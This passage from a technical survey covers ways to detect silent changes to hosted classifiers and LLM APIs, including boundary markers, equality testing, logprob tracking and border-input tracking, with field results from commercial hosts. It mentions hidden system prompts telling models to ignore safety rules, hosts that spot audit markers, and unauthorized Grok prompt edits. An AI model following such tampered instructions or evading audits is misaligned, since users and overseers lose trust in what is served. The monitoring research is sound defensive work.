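The assumption removes the modification from the formula, so the owner can compute the entropy from the original model alone. For the same reason, the proof shows less than it seems to. If nobody modifies the model, every Δyᵢ is zero, so their average is zero and the formula still gives log K. The formula measures how undecided the original model is, which is a reasonable but imperfect guide to how easily its label will flip. Isotropy is also a doubtful description of an attacker who wants stop signs labelled as speed limits and will deliberately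 push the boundary in one direction.

The evidence for IBSF is therefore experimental. To make a marker, Bai and colleagues take an ordinary image, select its K most probable classes, and adjust the pixels to maximise those classes' contribution to the entropy. A limit on the total adjustment keeps the image looking natural. Hoque and colleagues note that, for K of three or more, this pushes each selected probability towards 1/K.

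One of the hardest modifications to detect was a targeted attack, in which Bai and colleagues gave a single training image a wrong label and fine-tuned only the last layer. On CIFAR-10, one marker detected this attack 35.7% of the time at K = 2 and 65.2% at K = 10. If markers are independent, a key needs 11 markers for 99% sensitivity at K = 2 and 5 at K = 10. Both detection rates are below the 50% and 90% from the simple calculation, as expected if the markers lie near the tie instead of exactly on it and real modifications do not shift the classes' scores independently.

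At K = 10, IBSF's detection rate for targeted attacks was more than twice PublicCheck's on CIFAR-10, 89% higher on a collection of traffic signs, and 47% higher on ImageNet. With a large enough K, five IBSF markers detected every modified model in the study. Five sensitive samples or five PublicCheck markers sometimes missed the subtlest attacks. Five PublicCheck markers had caught every attack in Wang and colleagues' own tests, but none of those attacks was as slight as relabelling one training image.

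Sensitive samples did slightly better than IBSF in two cases, both involving a particular trojan with K = 2 and a single marker. IBSF's detection rate was 3.7% lower on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% lower on traffic signs. Bai and colleagues explain that this trojan heavily changes the last layer, where sensitive samples are designed to detect changes. IBSF did better than sensitive samples as K increased.

IBSF also needs less computation, because it never computes gradients with respect to the weights. For a vision model with 306 million weights, Bai and colleagues needed 8.4 seconds to make one marker with IBSF, compared with 18 seconds for PublicCheck and 193 seconds for sensitive samples.

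The two groups disagree about which markers look more natural. Wang and colleagues found that about 25% of their candidate images passed their test of visual similarity, compared with 1% of sensitive samples. Bai and colleagues judged from ImageNet examples that PublicCheck's images were the most obviously altered, citing a wolf with a distorted eye. Each group's preferred markers do well by its own standard, because Wang and colleagues used a similarity score that tolerates changes in texture and colour, while IBSF and sensitive samples limit how much the pixels can change.

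### Newer methods and a broader comparison

In *SDBF*, Bai and colleagues try to combine the two main approaches, which use gradients and decision boundaries. They look for inputs that lie on steep parts of the boundary, where classes tie and modifying the model changes the outputs strongly. According to Hoque and colleagues, the method makes the raw scores of the top K classes as equal and as large as possible.

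The same percentage changes in the scores can flip a label more easily when the scores are larger, even if the top class leads by the same amount. Suppose the two leading classes have scores of 10.1 and 10.0, and a modification lowers the first by 0.4% and raises the second by 0.4%. The lead shrinks from 0.1 to about 0.02, and the label stays the same. If the scores are 100.1 and 100.0, the same percentage changes move each score by about 0.4, and the label flips.

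MiSentry (2024) builds on the idea behind WGHT. WGHT checks which existing images change label after one small random change to the model. MiSentry uses a collection of modified models and alters an image until their predictions for it differ as much as possible from the original model's. It also keeps the original model's uncertainty about the image within the range for ordinary inputs, so that the altered image stands out less.

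Hoque and colleagues compared five of these methods on the same 270 modified models. They used three modern network designs and three image collections, with 500 markers of each kind for every combination. The table gives the average share of labels that changed and the key size that the standard formula gives for a modification with that triggering ratio.

| Markers | Labels changed | Markers for 99% sensitivity |
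|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 7.1% | 63 |
| Sensitive samples | 13.0% | 34 |
| MiSentry | 20.8% | 20 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 14 |
| IBSF | 45.8% | 8 |
| SDBF | 49.4% | 7 |

The results support choosing inputs near the decision boundary, especially where several classes tie. The best method cuts the key to a ninth of its length, a large reduction but well short of 103-fold. The shares are averages, so detecting the subtlest modifications requires a longer key than the last column suggests.

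Sensitive samples did far worse in Hoque and colleagues' tests than in the 2019 study by He and colleagues, where a single marker detected between 51% and 98% of modifications. The 2019 study used different attacks and older, mostly smaller networks. Hoque and colleagues did not test which of these differences matters, so an owner should at least measure the triggering ratio on modified copies of their own model before relying on a published figure.

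Hoque and colleagues also found that a dishonest host can often tell specially made markers from ordinary images, so a high triggering ratio is less useful if the host is looking for them.

Chauvin and colleagues also apply the boundary idea to language models, looking for prompts that leave two or more words tied as the most likely next word.

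## Defining stability when the same input can get different answers

Inputs near the decision boundary make good markers because a slight change in the weights can change their labels, but other slight disturbances can change them too. If a server adds the same numbers in a different order, the rounding changes, and an input with nearly tied classes may get a different label although nobody has changed the model. An owner who treats one changed label as proof of a change to the model will then raise a false alarm. How often this happens depends partly on what the owner counts as the output.

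### Finer outputs reveal more and vary more

He and colleagues checked a face-recognition model for a trojan through six kinds of interface. The table shows how often their markers missed it.

| What the service returns | Missed with 1 marker | With 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top label | 5.93% | 0.22% |
| Top label and its probability to two decimals | 0.43% | 0.00% |
| Probabilities to one decimal | 0.21% | 0.00% |
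| Probabilities to two decimals | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Top three labels | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Top five labels | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Even probabilities rounded to one decimal cut the miss rate by a factor of about 28. The top three labels reduced it further, perhaps because rounding turns most small probabilities into zero, while a ranked list still shows which of them is larger.

He and colleagues guarantee that their check never raises a false alarm, but they assume that the model is deterministic. If it isn't, the finer outputs are the most likely to vary. Rounding hides most of the noise, but not when a probability is close to a rounding threshold. For example, if an unchanged model's probability for a class varies between 0.7349 and 0.7351, its label stays the same, but a service that rounds to two decimal places will sometimes return 0.73 and sometimes 0.74.

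The owner can set a tolerance for probabilities, but not for labels, and ignore changes smaller than, for example, 0.01 in either direction. This works if the noise is small and the owner knows how small.

### Why an unchanged model can change its answer

Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of additions can affect a total. With three digits, 1230 + 4 gives 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 rounds to 1240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports 102 different totals from adding the same eight numbers in different orders.

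Thinking Machines Lab shows that a language model can answer the same prompt differently because the server processes it alongside other users' requests. The server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the additions depends on the size of the batch. A prompt sent at a busy moment therefore goes through the same calculation with different rounding from one sent at a quiet moment. The server would repeat its answers exactly if it received exactly the same batch again, but no single user controls the batch. The variation does not come from a graphics processor's many cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation. Repeating the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result every time.

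The hardware adds to the variation because a large service spreads its requests over many machines. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* notes that successive requests may reach different graphics processors.

Language models also vary on purpose. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It gives every token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities:

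P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / (the sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over every token j)

The service then draws the next token at random from these probabilities. The temperature T controls how much the draw favours tokens with high scores. As T approaches zero, the token with the highest score is almost always drawn, and services treat T = 0 as an instruction to always pick it.

At temperature T = 0, the first token of the answer is a label like an image classifier's. The prompt is the input, the vocabulary is the list of classes (128,256 for Meta's Llama 3), and the decision boundary is the set of prompts for which two or more tokens tie for the highest score. At higher temperatures, the service picks the label at random instead of always returning the most probable one.

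Setting T to zero removes the deliberate randomness but not the rounding. Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at T = 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens" and eight as "New York City", and other differences followed.

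The most common of the 80 answers appeared 78 times, so an owner who stored one full answer and compared it with a new one would raise a false alarm more than 92% of the time. Comparing only the first token would have raised no false alarms in these runs. Longer outputs contain more evidence about the model, but a single near-tie between tokens can change everything after it.

The host can remove this source of variation by keeping the order of additions the same for every batch size. With that change, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a test with a smaller model, the change increased the time needed to handle a set of requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same approach in SGLang, a program for running language models. This approach makes exact comparison possible again, at least until the hardware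 or software changes, but an owner with only query access cannot require the host to use it.

### Stability as equality of distributions

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare distributions of answers instead of single answers. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference model answers prompt x with y, and Q(y | x) the same probability for the model now running. The two count as equal if P = Q. Applied to a monitoring period, this makes a model stable if, at every moment t from t0 to te,

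P_t(y | x) = P_t0(y | x) for every prompt x and every answer y

Le Merrer and Trédan's definition is the special case in which a given input always gets the same label. That label has probability 1 and all others have probability 0, so the distributions are equal exactly when the labels are equal.

For models whose answers vary, the new definition covers changes that a comparison of top answers would miss. If a host raises the temperature from 0.5 to 1, the most likely first token stays the same for every prompt, but the less likely ones appear more often. Gao and colleagues criticise audits that always take the top token because these audits miss such changes, even though users often sample.

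The owner cannot see P or Q, only answers drawn from them, so the check becomes a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that P = Q, and the alternative is that they differ. The owner chooses a false-alarm rate α, often 5%, and the test must not reject a true null hypothesis more often than that. Its power is the probability that it detects a real difference, which corresponds to the sensitivity of a key. Lowering α reduces power unless the owner sends more queries, whereas with a deterministic classifier the false-alarm rate is zero without any loss of sensitivity.

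Detecting a change can take many queries. Suppose the toy classifier draws its answer at random from its probabilities. For input 5, the original answers "high" 73% of the time, and the version with its crossing at 4.7 does so 65% of the time. To detect this difference with 80% power at α = 5%, the owner needs roughly 460 answers from each version. If the service returned the probabilities, one query would be enough.

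No finite test can cover every prompt, so Gao and colleagues define P = Q for prompts drawn from a distribution π that the owner chooses. If π is uniform over 25 prompts, the test can support a conclusion about only those 25.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

With long answers, the owner may never see the same text twice, so counting how often each answer appears tells them little. Gao and colleagues instead ask how similar the answers are. They use a kernel k(y, y′), a function that scores the similarity of two answers to the same prompt, and estimate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

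MMD(P, Q) = E_PP[k(y, y′)] + E_QQ[k(y, y′)] − 2 × E_PQ[k(y, y′)]

The first term is the average similarity between two answers from P, the second between two answers from Q, and the third between one answer from each. If P = Q, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. If answers resemble others from the same model more than those from the other model, the result is positive.

For the randomised toy classifier, let k be 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. On input 5, two answers from the original match 60.7% of the time, two from the modified version 54.2%, and one from each 56.7%. The MMD is 0.607 + 0.542 − 2 × 0.567 = 0.015.

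For longer answers, Gao and colleagues use a kernel based on the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. It can detect some small differences with few samples, but it cannot detect others at all. Suppose one model writes "red car" or "blue bus" with equal probability, and another writes "red bus" or "blue car" with equal probability. Both models use each word equally often in the same position, so the MMD is zero even though they never give the same answer.

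An MMD estimate from a finite sample will rarely be exactly zero, even if nothing has changed. A permutation test shows how large it can get by chance. The owner pools the old and new answers, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the MMD. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffles whose MMD is at least as large as that of the unshuffled answers. If the p-value is below α, the owner rejects P = Q.

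In the laboratory, Gao and colleagues asked five models to continue 25 short Wikipedia passages by at most 50 tokens each. With ten answers per prompt, the Hamming test detected quantised and watermarked versions of the models with a median power of 77.4%. They also ran a harder test that compares characters, because commercial services often return text without showing how it divides into tokens. The table gives the harder test's power to detect replacements for Llama 3.1 8B at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

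| Replacement | Power |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, OLMo 7B or Llama 3 70B | 100% |
| The same model in a 4-bit format (nf4) | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% |
| The same model with a watermark | 32% |
| The same model in 8-bit integers | 7% |

The last figure is barely above the false-alarm rate, so this test is nearly useless for detecting 8-bit quantisation. The test is also more likely than not to miss the watermark.

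With enough samples, a strict test of P = Q will detect differences that don't matter to the owner. Gao and colleagues therefore let the null hypothesis include more than one acceptable model. They accept both the full-precision weights and the common 16-bit version, run a separate test against each, and raise an alarm only if both tests reject. If the service runs either accepted version, the false-alarm rate stays at or below α, though requiring both tests to reject reduces power somewhat. An owner could add a reference sample for each approved type of hardware in the same way.

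### Tracking log probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer, usually as logarithms, or logprobs. The model's scores determine these before any token is drawn at random, so sampling does not affect them, and the only remaining noise comes from rounding and hardware. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* presents a test that uses logprobs and needs only one token of output.

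1. Send the prompt "x", a single letter, N times at the start and N times later, and request one token with the logprobs of the top candidates.
2. List every token that appears in any response. Where a response omits one of them, fill in the lowest logprob in that response, since the missing value cannot be higher.
3. Average each token's logprob over the N early responses and over the N later ones.
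4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens.
5. Use a permutation test to find how often shuffled responses give a result at least as large.

A single arbitrary letter can work as a marker because fine-tuning and quantisation typically alter all of a model's weights, which slightly changes almost every output. Longer prompts improved the results by only about one percentage point, so the method doesn't need to search for sensitive inputs. Any input is sensitive to some degree when the owner can see continuous outputs, but a label changes only if the decision boundary moves across the input.

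To measure how small a change the test can detect, the study introduces a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 modified versions of a model by five methods: ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with LoRA (which uses less compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights), removing the smallest weights, removing random weights, and adding random noise to every weight. The changes range from slight to severe, with fine-tuning, for instance, running from 1 to 512 steps of one training example each. Five models of up to 8 billion weights gave 290 modified versions. To imitate a busy server, the study mixed the test prompts with other people's real requests.

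The study compares the method with two others, each using ten responses per prompt on each side of the comparison. One is the MMD test of Gao and colleagues. The other compares accuracy on each of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a test on a modified model produces a larger value than a test on an unmodified one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

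| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| MMD test | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for the first two overlap, so the advantage in accuracy over the algebra questions is uncertain. The costs differ by a factor of more than 2,000. They assume one round of queries an hour at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. A test needs ten new rounds, so an owner paying $0.14 a year waits ten hours for a complete new sample. Collecting a complete sample every hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

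A method's average score on TinyChange depends on how many slight modifications the benchmark contains, so the smallest change the method can detect is more informative. The smallest share of weights whose removal could be detected with an AUC of at least 0.9 was a half for the MMD test, a sixteenth for the algebra questions, and about a thousandth for logprob tracking, which was the smallest share tested. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning. In one small model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

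Checking only the first token can also miss changes. For example, a host could shorten answers at busy times by raising the score of the token that ends an answer, which might leave the first token's probabilities unchanged.

### Prompts on the boundary

Chauvin and colleagues designed Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT) for the many services that return no logprobs. Its markers are border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens tie for the highest score. They are equivalent to the boundary markers of image classifiers, with tokens as the classes. An unchanged model that picks at random between two tied tokens contradicts its earlier answer half the time, so border inputs would be very poor markers under the old definition of stability. They are the best available under the new definition because the stored distribution includes the tie.

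The case of two tokens shows why. Let g be the first token's lead in score over the second, so that its probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)). Suppose a small modification changes the lead at a rate d. The strength of the evidence in each answer depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the shift in the probabilities with the randomness of the draws. Its square is:

SNR² = d² × p(1 − p) / T²

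Lowering the temperature makes the division by T² push the ratio up. But if the first token leads, lowering T also drives p towards 1, and p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T² does. If the tokens tie, p stays at one half and p(1 − p) at one quarter. With d = 1, the formula gives these values:

| Temperature | SNR² with a lead of 1 | SNR² with a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 1 |
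| 0.1 | 0.0045 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 0.0000008 | 100 |

Chauvin and colleagues prove in general that, as the temperature approaches zero, SNR² falls to zero if a single token has the highest score and grows without limit if two or more tie. The growth requires that the modification change the tied scores by different amounts, since equal changes preserve the tie. Almost every direction of change does this. The theorem concerns very small modifications, and a large one can still change the answer to a prompt for which one token clearly scored highest.

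Exact ties occur because scores have limited precision, so nearly equal scores can round to the same number. Noise from batching can also tip a near-tie either way. A tester can therefore find border inputs simply by sending many random short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer. Three queries reveal an even tie between two tokens 75% of the time. From 20,000 prompts per model, Chauvin and colleagues found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs.

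This search depends on the same variation in outputs that makes exact comparison fail. A deterministic image classifier that always breaks ties the same way would return the same label all three times, so its owner would have to find the decision boundary by altering images or slightly changing the weights, as earlier methods do.

For each border input, the owner stores a larger sample of answers, such as 50. The simplest test raises an alarm if a token appears in the old sample or the new one but not in both. A small modification usually breaks the tie, so the model then gives only one of the two answers. The stored sample will almost certainly contain both, so the test hardly ever misses such a change.

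The test's main weakness is false alarms. An unchanged model evenly split between two tokens has a 25% probability of giving the same answer three times in a row, so a new sample of three would often raise a false alarm. With ten new answers, the probability falls to 0.2%. Chauvin and colleagues show that no test can do much better for two tied tokens, because the false-alarm and miss rates must add up to at least 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ with n answers in each sample.

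The experiments keep three new answers per prompt but combine five prompts. The test calculates the total variation distance for each prompt (half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each token), then averages it over the prompts. An unbroken tie gives a distance of about 0.25 on average, and a broken one gives 0.5. Five unbroken ties would all reach 0.5 in only about one test in a thousand. Five prompts with ten answers each also worked better than one prompt with 50. Varying image markers has a similar benefit.

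Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine models with an extended version of TinyChange that includes slighter modifications. With a full test every hour, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method, the MMD test at T = 0, reached 0.61 at that price, and reaching 0.88 cost $67 a year. B3IT detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87. Although it uses only tokens, it came close to logprob tracking in both accuracy and the cost of a full hourly test.

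The calculations assume that repeated answers are independent. But three queries sent in the same second may run on the same machine in the same batch, and so share the same rounding errors. Three identical answers are then closer to one observation than to three, and the false-alarm rate will be higher than calculated. Spacing the queries out should reduce this dependence.

### Tests for an owner with the original model, and for a customer without it

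A host that recognises a repeated prompt can answer it with the original model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids repetition by sending each prompt to the service only once. The auditor needs a trusted copy of the model, which a model owner has.

For each prompt, the auditor uses its copy to generate 100 answers. The auditor scores these and the service's single answer by how unlikely their tokens are. Each token's score is the logarithm of its rank in the copy's list of likely next tokens, and an answer's score is the average over its tokens. If the service's answer scores higher than 40 of the 100, its position r is 0.40. The auditor breaks ties at random.

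If the service runs the same model, its answer is just another draw from the same distribution, and r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Over many prompts, a modified model will tend to produce too many values in some part of that range. With n values sorted from smallest to largest, the Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they are from evenly spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + the sum, over i from 1 to n, of ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

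Zhu and colleagues also consider a host that sends only some queries to a cheaper model. They measure each test's statistical power as the share of those queries goes from none to all, and report the area under the resulting curve. With 100 queries to the service, the rank test scored 0.392 against a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.214 for the MMD test. The rank test scored between 0.858 and 0.895 against hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules. Against 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, every method they tried scored below 0.1.

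They also ran the tests on unmodified models that had moved from one type of graphics processor to another. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the rank test rejected equality in 5.8% to 9.4% of trials and the MMD test in 8.4% to 14.2%. Zhu and colleagues treat these models as equivalent, but an owner who expected one false alarm in twenty tests could get nearly three. The results also depend on which output is compared. When one provider left out the space at the start of each answer, the MMD test's rejection rate rose from 21% to 100% because every character was out of position. The rank test rejected equality in only 19% of trials.

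A customer without a copy of the model can use a simpler method. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asks models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and different models favour different answers. In a typical case, the most common answer makes up 71% of answers. Bruckner tested 165 models on 40 prompts (ten such tasks in four languages), usually collecting 30 answers per prompt.

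Bruckner compares two sets of answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. The owner accepts the model if the divergence, averaged over the prompts, is below a threshold. When the threshold was set so that the method wrongly rejected the right model as often as it wrongly accepted another, both error rates were 7.3% with all 40 prompts and 10.6% with eight prompts and about 120 queries.

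These rates are for telling one model from another, not for detecting a slight change to the same model. They are probably optimistic for monitoring, because Bruckner compared odd-numbered and even-numbered answers from the same collection period, when conditions were much the same. An owner compares answers collected months apart, such as in March and June.

### What repetition does to false alarms

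An owner who monitors a service runs the test repeatedly, and unless the classifier is deterministic, each run can raise a false alarm. At α = 5%, hourly tests of a model that never changes will raise about 438 false alarms a year. If the tests are independent, there is a 71% chance of at least one on any given day.

The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues do this when they test a service with three sets of prompts. To limit the chance of any false alarm to 5% over a year of hourly tests, the owner would raise an alarm only when a test's p-value was below 0.0000057. A permutation test with ten answers on each side cannot produce a p-value that small. There are 184,756 ways to split 20 answers into two groups of ten, and swapping the two groups gives the same difference, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/184,756, or about 0.000011.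 Eleven answers on each side would make an alarm possible, but only for a very clear change.

For its own hourly monitoring, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses a fixed threshold instead of p-values. It reports a change only when the difference between two adjacent days exceeds 1.0 and is at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. If the differences followed a bell curve, chance would practically never produce such a value. The study gives no false-alarm rate for the rule, and a threshold this high will miss some slight changes that the same statistic detected in the laboratory. Comparing whole days also helps because batch sizes vary with traffic over the day, and an owner who compared night-time answers with afternoon ones could mistake a busy server for a new model.

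Leshin and colleagues use e-values, which let an owner check the evidence after every answer and stop at any point. An e-value is a number that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed, so a large value is evidence of a change. It works like the money an owner would hold after starting with 1 unit and placing a fair bet against the null hypothesis.

Suppose a border input is evenly tied, meaning the classifier is equally likely to give either of two answers. The owner starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.8 whenever an answer repeats the previous one and by 0.2 whenever it differs. If the tie still holds and the answers are independent, repeats and changes are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1. By a basic theorem about fair bets, the stake then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If a modification breaks the tie, every answer is the same, and six repeats raise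 the stake to about 34.

A long quiet period makes this simple bet slow to react. After ten repeats and ten differences, the stake has fallen to about 0.00004, and it then takes 23 repeats in a row to reach 20. The owner can restart with a fresh stake, but each restart brings another 5% chance of a false alarm unless the owner also raises the threshold.

A safeguard that needs fewer queries is to collect new answers after an alarm and repeat the test. Two independent tests at α = 5% both give a false alarm only once in 400 times. The second test can also be larger, since the owner would rarely need it. But if the host has restored the original model in the meantime, the second test will find nothing, and the owner will dismiss a real change as noise.

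## What repeated queries to live services have found

Since 2020, several research groups have sent the same inputs to commercial services at different times and counted how often the answers changed. Most worked as ordinary customers, without a copy of the original model or a list of the provider's updates.

### Commercial classifiers from 2020 to 2022

For *Did the Model Change?*, Chen and colleagues ran twelve public datasets through commercial classifiers in spring 2020 and again in spring 2021. The datasets covered spoken commands, written reviews and facial expressions. They tested each dataset on three competing services, giving 36 pairs of service and dataset. Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in twelve of those pairs.

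Most of the differences were between one and three points, but Google's speech service changed by about 20 points on DIGIT, a set of 2,000 recordings of spoken digits. IBM's speech service lost 7 points on a larger collection of digits. The effect on a customer would have depended on their data. Amazon's service for judging reviews improved on three of the four collections and got worse on the fourth, while Microsoft's update to its emotion recogniser affected only one collection of faces.

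A rule based on accuracy misses label changes that cancel out. In *HAPI*, Chen and colleagues also compared the labels. They kept the 36 pairs, repeated the queries in 2022, and added 27 pairs from tasks with more complicated outputs, such as listing every object in a photograph. Performance had shifted in more than 60% of the 63 pairs. The study covered a longer period and different tasks, so the larger share does not mean that services had become less stable.

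Many labels can change even when overall accuracy changes little. Between 2020 and 2021, the accuracy of IBM's speech service on DIGIT rose by 4 points, but 20.6% of its labels (412 recordings) changed. The net gain was about 80 correct answers, so the new version may have got as many as 166 recordings wrong that the old one had got right. On one collection of faces, about 3% of Microsoft's labels changed while its accuracy hardly moved, so the one-point rule would have missed the change.

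These changes were probably ordinary updates, since providers of such services keep collecting data and retraining. Two rounds of queries a year apart show that the service changed at least once, but not when or how many times. More frequent rounds would have been expensive with datasets of this size. At Google's price of $15 per 10,000 images, a single pass through the largest dataset, with 287,401 faces, cost about $430.

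### Language models, checked every hour or every day

Cheaper tests have since made it possible to monitor many services at once. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sent the prompt "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each a single model at one provider's address, and collected over 1.7 million responses from ten providers.

The researchers did not know which endpoints had really changed, so they kept to their strict rule of counting a change only when the difference between two adjacent days exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's running mean. A difference of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities have typically moved by a factor of about 2.7.

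The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. In the table, an endpoint-year is one endpoint monitored for one year.

| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
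| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 189 | 37 | 0.86 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 were on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. Most of the endpoints served such models, which accounts for part of the imbalance. If the endpoints at Azure, OpenAI and xAI all served closed models, which fits the count, then each open-weight endpoint changed about 1.1 times a year on average and each closed one about 0.3 times. Although published weights don't change, each host chooses its own number format, software and hardware, and can change any of them. The rate for closed models rests on only three changes. OpenAI's endpoints showed no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 a year.

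No provider confirmed a change. When the researchers asked, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Some of the alarms may have trivial causes. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the host had altered how it converts tokens into text.

Chauvin and colleagues used their border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens tie, to monitor services that return only text. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, sending each one up to five prompts, three times each, once a day. They counted a change if the average distance from the stored answers stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four days. In a later test on 131 other endpoints, they only searched for border inputs, and found at least one on 78% of the endpoints.

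Eight endpoints met this rule, and one of the changes has a public explanation. On 29 January 2026 the hosting company Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral 7B to Ministral 3 14B, a different model with about twice as many weights, and noted this in its public changelog. It had also redirected requests for a DeepSeek model six days earlier. Chauvin and colleagues think that two other hosts, whose endpoints for the same DeepSeek model changed, may have made a similar swap.

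Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint-year, nearly three times the rate from logprob tracking. However, the two studies used different rules and mostly different endpoints, and 23 days is a short time.

Leshin and colleagues send about 800 short requests per round, typically every few hours, and compare the first tokens of the answers with a baseline. They first tested this method on a model they hosted themselves. It detected a new model family, a new model version, different serving software and 8-bit quantisation in the first round after each change, and raised no false alarms. A small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 rounds to detect.

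In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored Kimi K2 at several hosts. The endpoint run by Moonshot AI, the model's developer, did not change. At DeepInfra, nearly every round triggered an alarm. Since the system resets its baseline after each alarm, DeepInfra's answers must have kept changing from one round to the next. The company seems unlikely to have been replacing the model several times a day, so requests may have been reaching a varying mix of machines with different settings. The researchers accept that a change is hard to distinguish from constant instability at such an endpoint.

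The logprob rule might hardly have reacted to an endpoint like that, because constant fluctuation produces a large standard deviation and the rule's threshold is 12 standard deviations. The same host could therefore look like the least stable in one study and perfectly steady in another, so a customer comparing hosts needs figures from a single study.

### Hosts compared with the published weights

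In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 endpoints at nine providers with Meta's published weights for four Llama models. They prompted every endpoint to continue passages from Wikipedia, and also prompted those serving the two smaller models to write code and follow instructions. They ran each test on ten samples at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and failed an endpoint if the test detected a difference in at least five of them. If the samples are independent, an endpoint that matched Meta's weights would almost never fail.

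Eleven endpoints failed on at least one type of prompt: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. All those at Azure, DeepInfra, Together AI and Anyscale passed. Some deviations were large. On the Wikipedia passages, Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. The Perplexity version's answers also seemed less varied than the original's, which a wrong sampling setting could explain as easily as altered weights.

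A pass is weaker evidence. Together AI had openly said that it quantised its models, and it still passed every test, as one might expect from a method that rarely detects 8-bit versions. (One of the paper's three authors, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and says that the company had no part in the work.)

None of this is evidence of change over time. A host that quantised a model before launch and has not changed it since deviates from the published weights but is stable, so a check against its own earlier answers would never raise an alarm. If the host later went back to the original weights, that check would raise an alarm even though the service had moved closer to the published model. An owner with the original model can run both comparisons, but a customer of a closed model can only check for change.

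### Changes that companies have explained

Companies have publicly explained a few changes, usually after users complained. Three of these changes affected the version of xAI's chatbot Grok that replies to people on the social network X.

In February 2025, someone added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Users found the instruction by reading the prompt, which xAI had left visible.

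Early on 14 May 2025 somebody changed the prompt again, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites a user who had asked about a baseball player's salary. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI called the change "an unauthorized modification" that broke its internal policies.

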